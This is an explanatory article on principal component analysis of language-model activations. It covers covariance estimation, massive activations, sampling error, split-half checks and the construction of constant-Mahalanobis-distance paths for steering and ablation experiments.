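# Paths built from principal components of neural network activations, and whether principal directions are features

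## Activations, covariance and principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a statistical method, more than a century old, for finding the directions in which data points vary most. Researchers apply it to a neural network's activations, the numbers the network computes between its input and its output. In 1991, Jeffrey Elman ran PCA on the internal states of a small recurrent network and followed their trajectory as the network processed a sentence word by word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability (the study of the computations inside a network), mentions this as an early case.

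Elman observed a trajectory that the network produced by itself. A researcher can also construct one by moving an activation along a path built from the principal directions, running the rest of the network from the altered value, and examining the output. How much this experiment shows depends on where the path runs and on whether the directions correspond to anything in the model. Discussing these two issues separately requires some terminology.

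### Activation vectors and the residual stream

An activation vector is the list of numbers that one layer of a network produces for one input or, in a language model, for one token (a word or a piece of a word). These vectors typically have 768 to 12,288 entries, according to Northeastern University's *Week 4* course notes. A vector with $d$ entries is a point in a space of $d$ dimensions, and a dataset of activations is a cloud of such points.

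In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the vector that researchers most often study is the residual stream. This is a running vector, one per token, that each layer reads from and adds its own output to. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the residual stream after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + b_k),$$

where $h_0$ is the token's initial embedding, $a_k$ is the output of layer $k$'s attention module (which brings in information from other tokens) and $b_k$ is the output of its multilayer perceptron (which transforms each token's vector separately).

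Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that, because of this additive structure, rotating the residual stream and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match leaves the model's behavior unchanged. The residual stream therefore has no privileged basis, so there is no architectural reason to expect the 40th coordinate, taken alone, to mean anything. Meaningful directions have to be found some other way, and PCA is one of the methods that requires the least computation. It at least has the right symmetry, since rotating the activations rotates the principal directions with them.

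### Mean, covariance and eigenvectors

Suppose a researcher runs a model on a body of text and records the activation vector $x$ at one layer for many tokens. The mean $m = E[x]$ is the centre of the cloud. The activation covariance is

$$C = E[(x - m)(x - m)^T],$$

a symmetric $d \times d$ matrix. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ records how coordinates $i$ and $j$ vary together, and its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate. Nobody knows the true expectation, so in practice an average over the sample takes its place. Feucht (2026), in *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD*, tries this on made-up two-dimensional activations. The generating distribution had variances of 0.9 and 3.5 and a covariance of −0.8; 800 sampled points gave 0.95, 3.43 and −0.88. That is close, though two dimensions are a good deal easier than several thousand.

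An eigenvector of $C$ is a nonzero vector $v$ that $C$ only scales: $Cv = \lambda v$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. Because $C$ is symmetric, it has $d$ mutually perpendicular eigenvectors. The principal directions $v_1, v_2, \dots, v_d$ are these eigenvectors, scaled to length one and sorted from largest eigenvalue to smallest. The eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the activations along $v_i$, so $v_1$ is the direction of greatest variance, $v_2$ has the greatest variance among directions perpendicular to $v_1$, and so on. The sign of each $v_i$ is arbitrary, because $-v_i$ satisfies the same equation.

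The eigenvalues add up to the total variance, and the ratio $\lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$ is the explained variance of direction $i$. A direction with an explained variance of 40% accounts for 40% of the vectors' total squared distance from their mean. Explained variance does not measure how much the model's output depends on that direction.

Variances along different principal directions can differ enormously, so a step of a given length may be trivial along one and extreme along another. Whitened coordinates correct for this. They are the coordinates along the principal directions, each divided by its standard deviation:

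$$w_i = \frac{v_i^T (x - m)}{\sqrt{\lambda_i}}.$$

Over the dataset each $w_i$ has variance one, and no two of them correlate. The Mahalanobis distance of an activation from the mean is its ordinary distance in these coordinates,

$$D(x) = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_i^2} = \sqrt{(x - m)^T C^{-1} (x - m)}.$$

$D$ measures how far out a point lies in units of the cloud's width in that direction. (If some eigenvalues are zero, $C$ has no inverse, and the sum runs only over the directions with nonzero variance.) Feucht describes several other whitening methods. They differ from this one by a rotation of the whitened coordinates, which leaves $D$ unchanged.

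### A two-dimensional example

Take activations with two coordinates, mean zero, and covariance

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 \\ 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each coordinate has variance 5, and the two have a correlation of 3/5. The eigenvalues of $C$ are the solutions of $(5 - \lambda)^2 - 9 = 0$, which are $\lambda = 8$ and $\lambda = 2$. $C$ sends $(1,1)$ to $(8,8)$ and $(1,-1)$ to $(2,-2)$, so the unit-length principal directions are $v_1 = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $v_2 = (1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. The total variance is 10, of which $v_1$ explains 80% and $v_2$ explains 20%.

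The points $(2,2)$ and $(2,-2)$ both lie at an ordinary distance of $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.83$ from the mean. The first lies along $v_1$, where the standard deviation is also $\sqrt{8}$, so its Mahalanobis distance is 1. The second lies along $v_2$, where the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$, so its Mahalanobis distance is 2.

If the activations follow a Gaussian distribution (the multidimensional bell curve), their density at $x$ is proportional to $\exp(-D(x)^2/2)$. The density at $(2,2)$ is then about 4.5 times the density at $(2,-2)$. More generally, density is constant wherever $D$ is constant. For this covariance the curve $D = r$ has the equation

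$$5x_1^2 - 6x_1x_2 + 5x_2^2 = 16r^2,$$

which is an ellipse tilted at 45 degrees. Its half-length along $v_1$ is $r\sqrt{8}$ and its half-width along $v_2$ is $r\sqrt{2}$, so every one of these ellipses is twice as long as it is wide. The ellipse at $r = 1$ encloses about 39% of a Gaussian cloud, and the one at $r = 2$ about 86%.

### Contour paths

A contour path is a smooth curve in the span of some principal directions that keeps a constant Mahalanobis distance from the mean. In the example it runs along one of the ellipses, much as a walker might follow a contour line on a map without climbing or descending. Starting from $(2,2)$ and going a quarter of the way round the ellipse $D = 1$ leads to $(1,-1)$, with $(2.12, 0.71)$ as the halfway point. (The formula is a cosine and a sine, each scaled by the square root of an eigenvalue.)

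By contrast, the straight line from $(2,2)$ to $(1,-1)$ cuts inside the ellipse, and the Mahalanobis distance drops to 0.71 at its midpoint. A circle around the mean through $(2,2)$ keeps the ordinary length of the vector fixed, but it passes through $(2,-2)$, where the Mahalanobis distance is twice its value at $(2,2)$. In more than two dimensions, the points at a given Mahalanobis distance form an ellipsoid, and a contour path is one curve on its surface.

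"Contour path" is not an established term, and searching for it turns up other uses of the words. *Principal Manifold Flows* (2022), for instance, uses "contour" together with principal components in work on normalizing flows, which are generative models that turn simple noise into data through an invertible function. Its contours follow principal components computed from the function's derivatives at each point and are unrelated to constant distance from a mean.

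### Features, superposition and interventions

The word "feature" has no settled definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A feature could be any function of the input, but that is too loose, because cat and car seem like features while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" seem like mixtures of them. It could be any property that humans find understandable, but that would exclude, say, a chemical structure that a protein-folding model discovered before any chemist did. They lean towards defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and they concede that this is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues add a causal condition, requiring a feature's activity to affect the model's behaviour as well as predict the presence of a concept.

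For judging principal directions, a useful definition of a feature is a property of the input that the model represents and uses. Use is the harder condition to meet, because an activation can contain information that a researcher can read but no later layer uses.

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents features as directions, so an activation is roughly a weighted sum $\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$ of feature directions $\phi_i$, with weights $\alpha_i$ that depend on the input. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version of the hypothesis, which covers only some concepts, but substantial counterevidence to the strong version, which covers all of them. Whether a particular feature corresponds to a direction therefore needs to be tested.

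If features are directions, a network may have far more features than dimensions. In this arrangement, called superposition, the feature directions cannot all be perpendicular, so they interfere with one another a little. Elhage and colleagues produced it in a small network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important and dropped the other three, which they liken to PCA. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Features that are rarely active are seldom active together, so the interference causes less error. The idea that large language models also use superposition is widely held but still a hypothesis.

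A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool that researchers built with superposition in mind. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The dictionary usually holds several times more directions than the activation has dimensions, and they need not be perpendicular. In the standard version, training minimises

$$\|h - Wz\|^2 + \beta \|z\|_1,$$

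where $h$ is the activation, the columns of $W$ are the dictionary directions, and $z$ holds the weights. The second term pushes most weights to zero, and the constant $\beta$ sets how hard it pushes. PCA, by contrast, returns at most $d$ directions, all perpendicular, and generally uses every one of them to describe every activation.

Steering means changing an activation during a run in order to change the model's output. A common method is to collect activations for two contrasting sets of prompts, subtract one mean from the other, and add a multiple of the difference to new activations. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports that adding an English-to-Chinese vector at layer 16 of Llama 3.1, an open-weight language model from Meta, made the model produce Chinese characters on 59% of 10,000 held-out tokens and non-Chinese characters on 17%.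 The rest belonged to no particular language. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) varies the multiple, fits a straight line to the model's average preference for the target answer over its opposite, and defines steerability as the slope of that line.

Ablation removes a direction's contribution from an activation to see what the model loses. For a unit direction $v$, replacing $x$ with $x - (v^T(x - m))\,v$ sets the coordinate along $v$ to its mean without changing the components perpendicular to $v$. Some researchers set the coordinate to zero instead, which differs substantially when the mean along $v$ is far from zero.

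### Whether the path is sensible and whether the directions mean anything

Natural activations occupy a lower-dimensional and possibly curved region of activation space, called the activation manifold. If an activation is moved outside this region, the later layers receive a vector unlike any they normally process, and the resulting output may be poor evidence of how the model ordinarily works.

In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), for example, the starting activations led a language model to predict numbers from a bell curve centred on 300, and a second set led it to predict numbers from a bell curve of the same width centred on 700. Adding part of the difference between the two sets' mean activations to the starting activations moved the centre of the predictions to 500. But the predicted distribution was far too wide, because the straight line had left the curved region where the model's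 bell-curve activations lie.

To judge whether a path is a sensible place to move an activation, we need to compare the points on it with activations that occur naturally. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) makes this comparison during steering. It projects activations onto their leading principal directions, computes Mahalanobis distances there, and counts a point as in-distribution if its distance is below the 95th percentile of distances in the data. The method uses the principal directions only as coordinates, so it would work just as well if none of them corresponded to anything meaningful.

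Principal components can describe the activations well even if their directions don't match features that the model represents and uses. Testing for such a match calls for evidence about the model's behaviour, such as the results of ablation and steering. Suppose that the two coordinates in the worked example were the strengths of a cat feature and a car feature that tend to occur together. The ellipses would still describe the activations well, and a contour path along one of them would stay near plausible activations. But the principal directions would be "cat plus car" and "cat minus car", mixtures that Elhage and colleagues hesitate to call features. If the two eigenvalues were equal, the ellipse would become a circle and any perpendicular pair of directions would serve equally well as principal components. *The curse of isotropy* (2023) therefore recommends interpreting the subspace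 in such cases instead of the individual components.

Conversely, a path can leave the data even when a principal direction it uses tracks a real property of the input. Suppose activations form two tight clusters, one for English text and one for Chinese, with $v_1$ running from one to the other. Then $v_1$ tracks the language of the text, and the model may well respond when a researcher pushes an activation along it. But a contour path from the English cluster around to the Chinese one would spend most of its length in the gap between them, at an ordinary Mahalanobis distance from the mean yet far from any activation the model has produced.

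## Estimating the principal directions of a model's activations

The activation covariance $C$ depends on which activations the researcher collects. Two people can run PCA correctly on the same model and get unrelated principal directions if they use different text, layers, or token positions, take different numbers of samples, keep different numbers of components, or differ in whether they subtract the mean or rescale each vector.

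### Dataset and layer

PCA only finds what varies in the sample. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the activations come from Chinese text and the rest from English, and the two groups' means differ by a vector $\delta$. This adds $p(1-p)\,\delta\delta^T$ to the covariance. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 in an even mixture but only about 0.01 with 1% Chinese text. The difference then contributes about 25 times less variance, so the language direction may rank much lower even though the model is the same.

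Averaging activations before PCA also changes which variation the components capture. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) ran GPT-2 and LLaMa-7B on passages from old books, using 131,072 tokens for each model. For their plots of sequence position, they first averaged the activations over passages and layers, so only position could vary. This works well for studying position, but the resulting directions needn't be the leading ones for individual tokens.

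The choice of layer can matter just as much. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured the share of variance explained by the first principal direction through Pythia-160M, a small open language model with 12 layers, numbered from 0. The share is 5% for the token embeddings, 21% after layer 1, 59% after layer 2 and 93% after layer 3. It stays above 90% through layer 7, then falls to 45% at layer 10. In copies of the model with random weights, it is roughly 4–5% throughout, so the concentration of variance comes from training rather than from the architecture alone.

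Some researchers pool activations from several layers. Activation vectors tend to get longer with depth, so the later layers dominate the pooled covariance. Ning and colleagues rescaled every vector to unit length for this reason, and their pooled plots then showed a clear progression from layer to layer. It makes more sense to estimate the directions at a single layer if the path will be used to alter activations only at that layer.

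### The first token and massive activations

The jump in Pythia-160M's early layers comes from massive activations, which are coordinates or tokens whose activations are many times larger than the rest. According to Delisle and Tan, early multilayer perceptrons produce these activations, which create attention sinks, tokens that attract attention largely regardless of their content. The sink is usually the first token in a sequence.

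The mixture formula shows why a few such tokens can dominate the first component. If the ordinary activations have a total variance of 1, and 1% of tokens lie 50 units away in a common direction, these tokens add $0.0099 \times 2500 \approx 25$ to the variance along that direction. That direction then explains about 96% of the total variance, so the other 99% of tokens have almost no effect on the first principal direction.

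Delisle and Tan took activations from the middle layers of ten models as they processed Wikipedia text. The models were GPT-2, four sizes of Pythia, two of Llama-3.1, two of Gemma-2, and Qwen-2.5-7B. The share of variance explained by the first principal direction ranged from 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen.

Delisle and Tan were mainly concerned with the effect on SAEs. An SAE can score very well by reproducing the first component. Their SAE for Qwen explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance in the other directions. The features that looked most important were also unreliable. In five of the models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no counterpart in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. When Delisle and Tan removed the first component before training and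 added it back afterwards, the share of top-50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. In Pythia-160M, removing up to 49 further components gave little or no extra benefit, so the problem there was mostly confined to the first.

A simpler remedy for PCA itself is to leave some tokens out of the estimate. This works very well in some models and hardly at all in others. The table shows the percentage of variance that the first principal direction explains when Delisle and Tan refit it on different sets of tokens.

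| Model | All tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 | 96.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5 | 66.7 | 14.9 |

In GPT-2 and Llama, the dominant direction comes almost entirely from the first token. Pythia and Qwen also have massive activations at later positions, and Gemma's are mainly on special tokens, such as the marker that opens a text. Running the model without that marker doesn't reliably solve the problem. The first direction's share fell to 9% in Gemma but rose to 98% in Llama, where it was still 91% after dropping the first position. Ning and colleagues found a similar effect in the older LLaMa-7B, where nearly any vocabulary token has a very long activation vector when it comes first.

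Passage length also affects how much variance the first direction explains, because early tokens make up a smaller share of longer passages. In Pythia-160M, the first direction explained 88% of the variance with full chunks of 128 tokens, 67% with chunks of 512 tokens, and 33% with contexts of 2,049 tokens. Such percentages are therefore hard to compare unless the passage lengths are reported.

Another option is to drop unusually long activations, wherever they occur. In Qwen3-8B-Base, Delisle and Tan removed activations longer than five times the median length. That was only 0.8% of them, but at layer 7 the first direction's share fell from 99.7% to 2.9%. The cutoff needs checking at each layer. At layer 30, cutoffs of five or ten times the median reduced the share from 75% to 8%, while a cutoff of twenty times removed nothing.

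Leaving these tokens out of the estimate doesn't change the model, but deleting their large component inside the model can do serious damage. When Delisle and Tan replaced the coordinate along the first direction with its mean, Llama-3.1-8B's prediction loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61 nats per token. When they used a separate mean for each token position, the loss stayed at 2.60. The model evidently needs the large value at the first position but seems not to need much token-to-token variation in it.

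### Vector length, centring and rescaling

In Pythia-1.4B, an activation's coordinate along the first principal direction mostly reflects the activation's length. Delisle and Tan found a correlation above 0.999 between the two across 65,535 activations at layer 12. This held at the first position and at later ones.

The geometry is simple. In this model the mean activation $m$ lies nearly along $v_1$ (the absolute cosine between them is 0.949). If $m \approx \mu v_1$, an activation whose centred coordinate along $v_1$ is $c$, and whose other components are comparatively small, has length

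$$\|x\| \approx |\mu + c|.$$

As long as $\mu + c$ keeps the same sign, length is a straight-line function of $c$.

Centring is an obvious suspect when people disagree about this. PCA without centring uses the eigenvectors of

$$E[xx^T] = C + mm^T,$$

and a long mean can supply the first one by itself. If the activations have variance 1 in every direction and a mean of length 10, uncentred PCA finds an eigenvalue of 101 along the mean and 1 everywhere else. After centring, no direction stands out at all. Ning and colleagues skip centring, because they want the origin to stay in place in their plots. Delisle and Tan credit Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues (2026) with showing how long tokens can make one direction dominate uncentred activations.

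But Delisle and Tan do centre the activations, and they still find the link with length. The massive tokens shift the mean and create the largest variance, both in roughly the same direction, so subtracting the mean doesn't remove their effect. I expect centring to matter much more once those tokens are removed.

Normalisation also explains some of the disagreement. *Geometric Phase Extraction from Transformer Hidden States* (Sato, 2026), a self-published record, reports that the first two principal directions explain 96% of the variance in GPT-2 but 16% in GPT-1, a model of nearly the same size and design. Sato attributes the gap to the placement of layer normalisation, which brings each vector to a standard scale. GPT-1 normalises the residual stream itself after each addition, whereas GPT-2 normalises only the copy that each module reads, so the stream can grow. Normalisation has a similar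 effect in Pythia-160M, where the first direction explains 64% of the variance just before the final normalisation and 6% just after it.

Sato also concludes that middle-layer activations in GPT-2-type models lie on a roughly two-dimensional surface. In GPT-2, this two-dimensional structure seems to come from the first token. With the first position excluded, the first principal direction explains only 3.9% of the variance, so the first two together explain at most 7.8%.

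There is another hint that the match with length depends on which tokens are present. Delisle and Tan tried to predict how much attention each later token gives, in the next layer, to the first token. In Llama-3.1-8B, length accounted for 17% of the variation and the coordinate along the first direction for 1%, so the two can't be interchangeable among Llama's ordinary tokens. In the Pythia models and Qwen, where massive activations also occur later in the text, the two performed almost identically, and both did poorly.

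The first component is also a poor linear predictor of token frequency. Delisle and Tan fitted linear predictors of each token's log frequency in eight models and tested them on separate articles. The coordinate along the first direction gave an $R^2$, the share of variation predicted, of 0.000 to 0.014, while the full activation gave 0.915 to 0.945. This comparison is a bit unfair because it sets one number against thousands. But removing the first component from the full activation barely worsened the prediction, and the better random directions predicted frequency better than the first principal direction in every model. Frequency does have some relationship to the size of the coordinate, with a rank correlation of about 0.54 in Pythia-1.4B. A few enormous values probably distort the linear fit.

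Rescaling each activation to unit length, $x \mapsto x/\|x\|$, limits how much any one token can affect the principal directions, since no two unit vectors are more than 2 apart. This let Ning and colleagues keep the first token in their position plots. But the principal directions then describe rescaled activations, so a path built from them needs a length restored before it goes back into the model, and natural lengths vary. Subtracting the mean and then rescaling also gives different vectors from rescaling and then subtracting the mean.

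### Number of samples

Even when the earlier choices are sensible, a finite sample produces principal directions that the true covariance doesn't have. The spiked covariance model is a standard way to calculate how large this error is. It assumes that the activations have variance 1 in every direction except a few, the spikes, where the variance is larger. Suppose there is a single spike with variance $\ell$, and let $\gamma = d/n$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $n$ is the number of samples.

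Without the spike, every true eigenvalue is 1, but the sample eigenvalues spread out between $(1-\sqrt{\gamma})^2$ and $(1+\sqrt{\gamma})^2$, according to the Marchenko–Pastur law. With four samples per dimension, $\gamma = 0.25$, and they run from 0.25 to 2.25. Someone who plotted them would see a smooth decline and might well start interpreting the top few, even though they differ only because of sampling noise.

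A spike separates from this noise only if

$$\ell > 1 + \sqrt{\gamma},$$

which is 1.5 in the example. Below that threshold, the leading sample direction has essentially nothing to do with the true one. Above it, the squared cosine between the two is

$$\cos^2\theta = \frac{1 - \gamma/(\ell-1)^2}{1 + \gamma/(\ell-1)}.$$

For a true variance of 2 this gives $0.75/1.25 = 0.6$, an angle of about 39 degrees. So the direction is detectable, with a sample eigenvalue of 2.5 against a noise limit of 2.25, but the estimate of it is still poor. More samples help:

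| Samples per dimension | Samples if $d = 4096$ | Largest noise eigenvalue | Detection threshold | Squared cosine at variance 2 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4,096 | 4.00 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 16,384 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 25 | 102,400 | 1.44 | 1.2 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 409,600 | 1.21 | 1.1 | 0.98 |

These results hold in the limit of large $d$ and $n$, and they assume independent samples without extreme outliers. Real activations break both assumptions, and their background variance isn't the same in every direction. Tokens from one passage share a topic and a style, so the 131,072 LLaMa tokens that Ning and colleagues collected from 64 passages contain less information than the same number of independent draws. Adding new passages usually improves the estimate more than adding tokens from the same passages.

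Estimating the strongest directions takes far fewer samples. Delisle and Tan estimated the first direction from 50,000 activations, about 12 per dimension in a model with 4,096 dimensions. That is plenty for a direction with 95% of the variance, but it could be too few for one whose variance is barely above the background.

Noise also distorts Mahalanobis distance, because the estimate divides by eigenvalues that are too small in some directions. With $\gamma = 0.25$ and Gaussian data, the average squared distance of a fresh activation is about a third too large when computed over all $d$ directions. A contour path built from such an estimate therefore isn't quite at its nominal distance.

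### Number of components and small eigenvalue gaps

A common rule is to keep enough components to explain a set percentage of the variance, say 99%. Massive activations make this rule useless. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it would keep a single component. Delisle and Tan set the first component aside and measured how much of the remaining variance the next 64 explained. Those 64 left 59% unexplained in Qwen, and between 34% and 74% across nine models. The percentage is more informative when calculated after dealing with the massive tokens, or when reported separately for the variance outside the first component.

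Keeping more components retains more of the activation but brings in directions that the sample determines badly. Some of these are real directions with nearly equal eigenvalues. To see the problem, take two true principal directions as the axes, let their eigenvalues differ by a gap $g$, and suppose that sampling adds an error $\varepsilon$ to the off-diagonal entry of the covariance:

$$\begin{pmatrix} \lambda + g & \varepsilon \\ \varepsilon & \lambda \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tan 2\theta = \frac{2\varepsilon}{g}.$$

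Here $\theta$ is the angle by which the estimated axes turn. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a gap of 0.02, $\tan 2\theta = 1$ and the axes turn by 22.5 degrees. With the same error and a gap of 1, they turn by about 0.6 degrees. If the gap is zero, any nonzero error turns them by 45 degrees.

An error of 0.01 isn't unusual. For $n$ independent Gaussian samples, the typical error is $\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2/n}$, so when both eigenvalues are near 1, it takes about 10,000 samples to reduce the error to 0.01. Reducing the angle from 22.5 degrees to 3 degrees takes about a million samples.

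This rotation does not change the plane that contains the two directions. The plane moves only if errors mix it with directions outside it, and how much they do so depends on the gap between its eigenvalues and the others. This is a reason to interpret the plane rather than its axes, and to cut the list of components at a large gap between eigenvalues rather than at a round number.

### A split-half check

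A researcher can test all this directly by estimating the directions twice, on two random halves of the documents. All the tokens from one document stay in the same half. The researcher applies the same exclusions, centring and rescaling to each half, then computes the top $k$ principal directions, $a_1, \dots, a_k$ for one half and $b_1, \dots, b_k$ for the other.

First compare single vectors, using $|a_i^T b_i|$ so that the arbitrary signs don't matter. Then compare the subspaces with

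$$s_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(a_i^T b_j)^2.$$

This score is 1 if the two sets span the same subspace and 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular. It equals the average squared cosine of the principal angles between the subspaces. Delisle and Tan use the same measure to compare groups of SAE features and give its expected value for random subspaces, which is $k/d$ when both have dimension $k$.

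Computing the chance level matters because a high score can be close to chance. In GPT-2, the feature groups from different SAE runs scored 0.683, but chance would give 0.592. The score in Pythia-6.9B was lower, at 0.274, but further above its chance level of 0.029.

Suppose two directions turn by 45 degrees within their plane between the two halves. Each single-vector cosine is then 0.71, while $s_2$ is 1. Only the plane is reproducible, so a path may use it, but the individual axes shouldn't be named. If the subspace score is also low, the remedy is more documents or a different $k$. Computing $s_k$ for a range of $k$ helps in choosing one, because the score tends to dip when the cutoff falls inside a group of similar eigenvalues.

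The check somewhat understates the accuracy of the full-data estimate, because each half has only half the data. In the spiked example with $\gamma = 0.25$ overall, each half has $\gamma = 0.5$, and the squared cosine between the estimated and true directions falls from 0.6 to 0.33. The errors in the two halves are independent, so the cosine between the two estimates is also about 0.33. But a direction created by massive activations will usually pass with a cosine close to 1, because both halves contain plenty of first tokens.

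## Constructing the path

Once a pair of principal directions, or at least the plane they span, has passed the split-half check, constructing a path takes only a few lines of arithmetic. One construction traces an ellipse around the mean activation. The other starts from an activation the model produced and changes only two of its coordinates. Some published steering methods are similar to these constructions.

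### The mean-centred ellipse

1. Estimate the mean $m$ and choose two principal directions. Call them $v_1$ and $v_2$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, though they needn't be the top two.
2. Choose a radius $r$, measured in standard deviations.
3. For each angle $t$ between 0 and 360 degrees, compute
$$x(t) = m + r\left(\sqrt{\lambda_1}\cos t\; v_1 + \sqrt{\lambda_2}\sin t\; v_2\right).$$
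4. Put $x(t)$ in place of the layer's activation at the chosen token and run the remaining layers.

The whitened coordinates of $x(t)$ are $r\cos t$, $r\sin t$ and zero everywhere else, so $D^2 = r^2(\cos^2 t + \sin^2 t) = r^2$ at every angle.

In the earlier example, the mean is zero, the eigenvalues are 8 and 2, and the directions are $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. With $r = 1$ the formula simplifies to

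$$x(t) = (2\cos t + \sin t,\; 2\cos t - \sin t).$$

The table follows a quarter of this ellipse and, beside it, the straight line between the same endpoints.

| Angle | Point on ellipse | Ordinary length | Point on line | Mahalanobis distance on line |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0° | (2.00, 2.00) | 2.83 | (2.00, 2.00) | 1.00 |
| 30° | (2.23, 1.23) | 2.55 | (1.67, 1.00) | 0.75 |
| 45° | (2.12, 0.71) | 2.24 | (1.50, 0.50) | 0.71 |
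| 60° | (1.87, 0.13) | 1.87 | (1.33, 0.00) | 0.75 |
| 90° | (1.00, −1.00) | 1.41 | (1.00, −1.00) | 1.00 |

On the ellipse the Mahalanobis distance stays at 1, but the ordinary length halves.

### The anchored path

1. Record a real activation $x_0$ and compute its whitened coordinates $w_1$ and $w_2$ along the chosen pair.
2. Rotate those two coordinates by an angle $t$:
$$w_1(t) = w_1\cos t - w_2\sin t, \qquad w_2(t) = w_1\sin t + w_2\cos t.$$
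3. Leave every other coordinate unchanged and convert back:
$$x(t) = x_0 + \sqrt{\lambda_1}\,(w_1(t) - w_1)\,v_1 + \sqrt{\lambda_2}\,(w_2(t) - w_2)\,v_2.$$

A rotation doesn't change $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, and the other terms in $D^2$ stay the same, so $D$ is constant. At $t = 0$ the formula returns $x_0$ exactly, which is a useful test of the code.

Suppose the example has a third coordinate with variance 1, uncorrelated with the others. The activation $(3, 1, 2)$ has whitened coordinates $(1, 1, 2)$ and a Mahalanobis distance of $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.45$. Rotating the first two whitened coordinates by 45 degrees gives $(0, 1.41, 2)$, which converts back to the activation $(1.41, -1.41, 2)$. Rotating them by 90 degrees instead gives the activation $(-1, -3, 2)$. The distance stays at 2.45 throughout the rotation. A mean-centred ellipse with $r = \sqrt{2}$ passes through the same values of the first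 two coordinates, but its third coordinate is always 0, so its distance is 1.41.

This difference becomes very large with thousands of coordinates. In a Gaussian cloud with 4,096 dimensions, $D^2$ averages 4,096, so a typical activation has a Mahalanobis distance of about 64, while every point on a mean-centred ellipse with $r = 2$ has a distance of 2. Raising $r$ to 64 wouldn't help, because no real activation is 64 standard deviations out in a single plane. The anchored path is usually better for interventions in a running model because it preserves the rest of $x_0$. The mean-centred ellipse is easier to plot and doesn't depend on one arbitrary activation. With either formula, the path may still be far from real activations.

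The published method most similar to the anchored path is the one in *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025). It rotates an activation within a fixed plane and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged, but it uses ordinary coordinates, so the rotation preserves length, not Mahalanobis distance. One axis of the plane is the difference between mean activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. The other comes from PCA on difference vectors from different layers, rather than on activations.

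Vu and Nguyen argue for preserving length because many recent models normalise the copy of the activation that each module reads. This argument has some merit, but if a path halves the length of the vector in the residual stream, whatever the later layers add has about twice the relative effect.

They describe rotating *by* an angle and rotating *to* an angle, and a contour path allows the same choice. Rotating by 30 degrees turns every activation equally, so activations that pointed in different directions still do. Rotating to 30 degrees gives them all the same direction within the plane, whatever the input. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) attributes the method's weak results on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) to this loss of variation, but accepts that the method works for more binary behaviours such as refusal.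 The anchored path above rotates by an angle, and I'd keep it that way unless the experiment needs every activation at the same angle.

### Components and radius

The first two components are often a bad pair to use, though they are the obvious choice. In the earlier calculation, 1% of tokens lay 50 units from the rest and created nearly all the variance. The standard deviation along the first direction was about 5, so an ellipse with $r = 1$ extends about 5 units to either side of the mean. Along that direction, ordinary tokens lie within a unit or so of the mean and the outlying 1% are nearly 50 units away, so the path passes through a region with almost no tokens.

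If two eigenvalues are nearly equal, the individual axes are unreliable, so it makes sense to use both directions or neither. With both, the ellipse is close to a circle, and rotating the axes moves the starting point but hardly changes the curve.

The path can also rotate in the plane of two components after the first. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) uses the first component as the axis of a cylinder and the second and third as the plane perpendicular to it. In the small language model Gemma-2B-IT, the three components explain on average 79%, 12% and 4% of the variance in optimised steering vectors, so these percentages don't carry over to activations.

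The researcher has to choose the radius of a mean-centred ellipse. If the two whitened coordinates are Gaussian, a circle of radius $r$ encloses a fraction $1 - e^{-r^2/2}$ of the activations, which reaches 95% at $r \approx 2.45$. Real activations aren't exactly Gaussian, so it is better to compute $\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2}$ for every activation in the sample and use the median as the default radius. The 95th percentile is a reasonable maximum, similar to the cutoff in *In-Distribution Steering*.

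Engineers already cap the distance this way in shape optimisation. *Generative Models for Anomaly Detection and Design-Space Dimensionality Reduction in Shape Optimization* (2023) fixes a maximum Mahalanobis distance before searching a reduced space of designs. Without this limit, almost all designs produced by a uniform random search of that space would be far from the original mean, and the deformations tend to get stranger as the distance grows.

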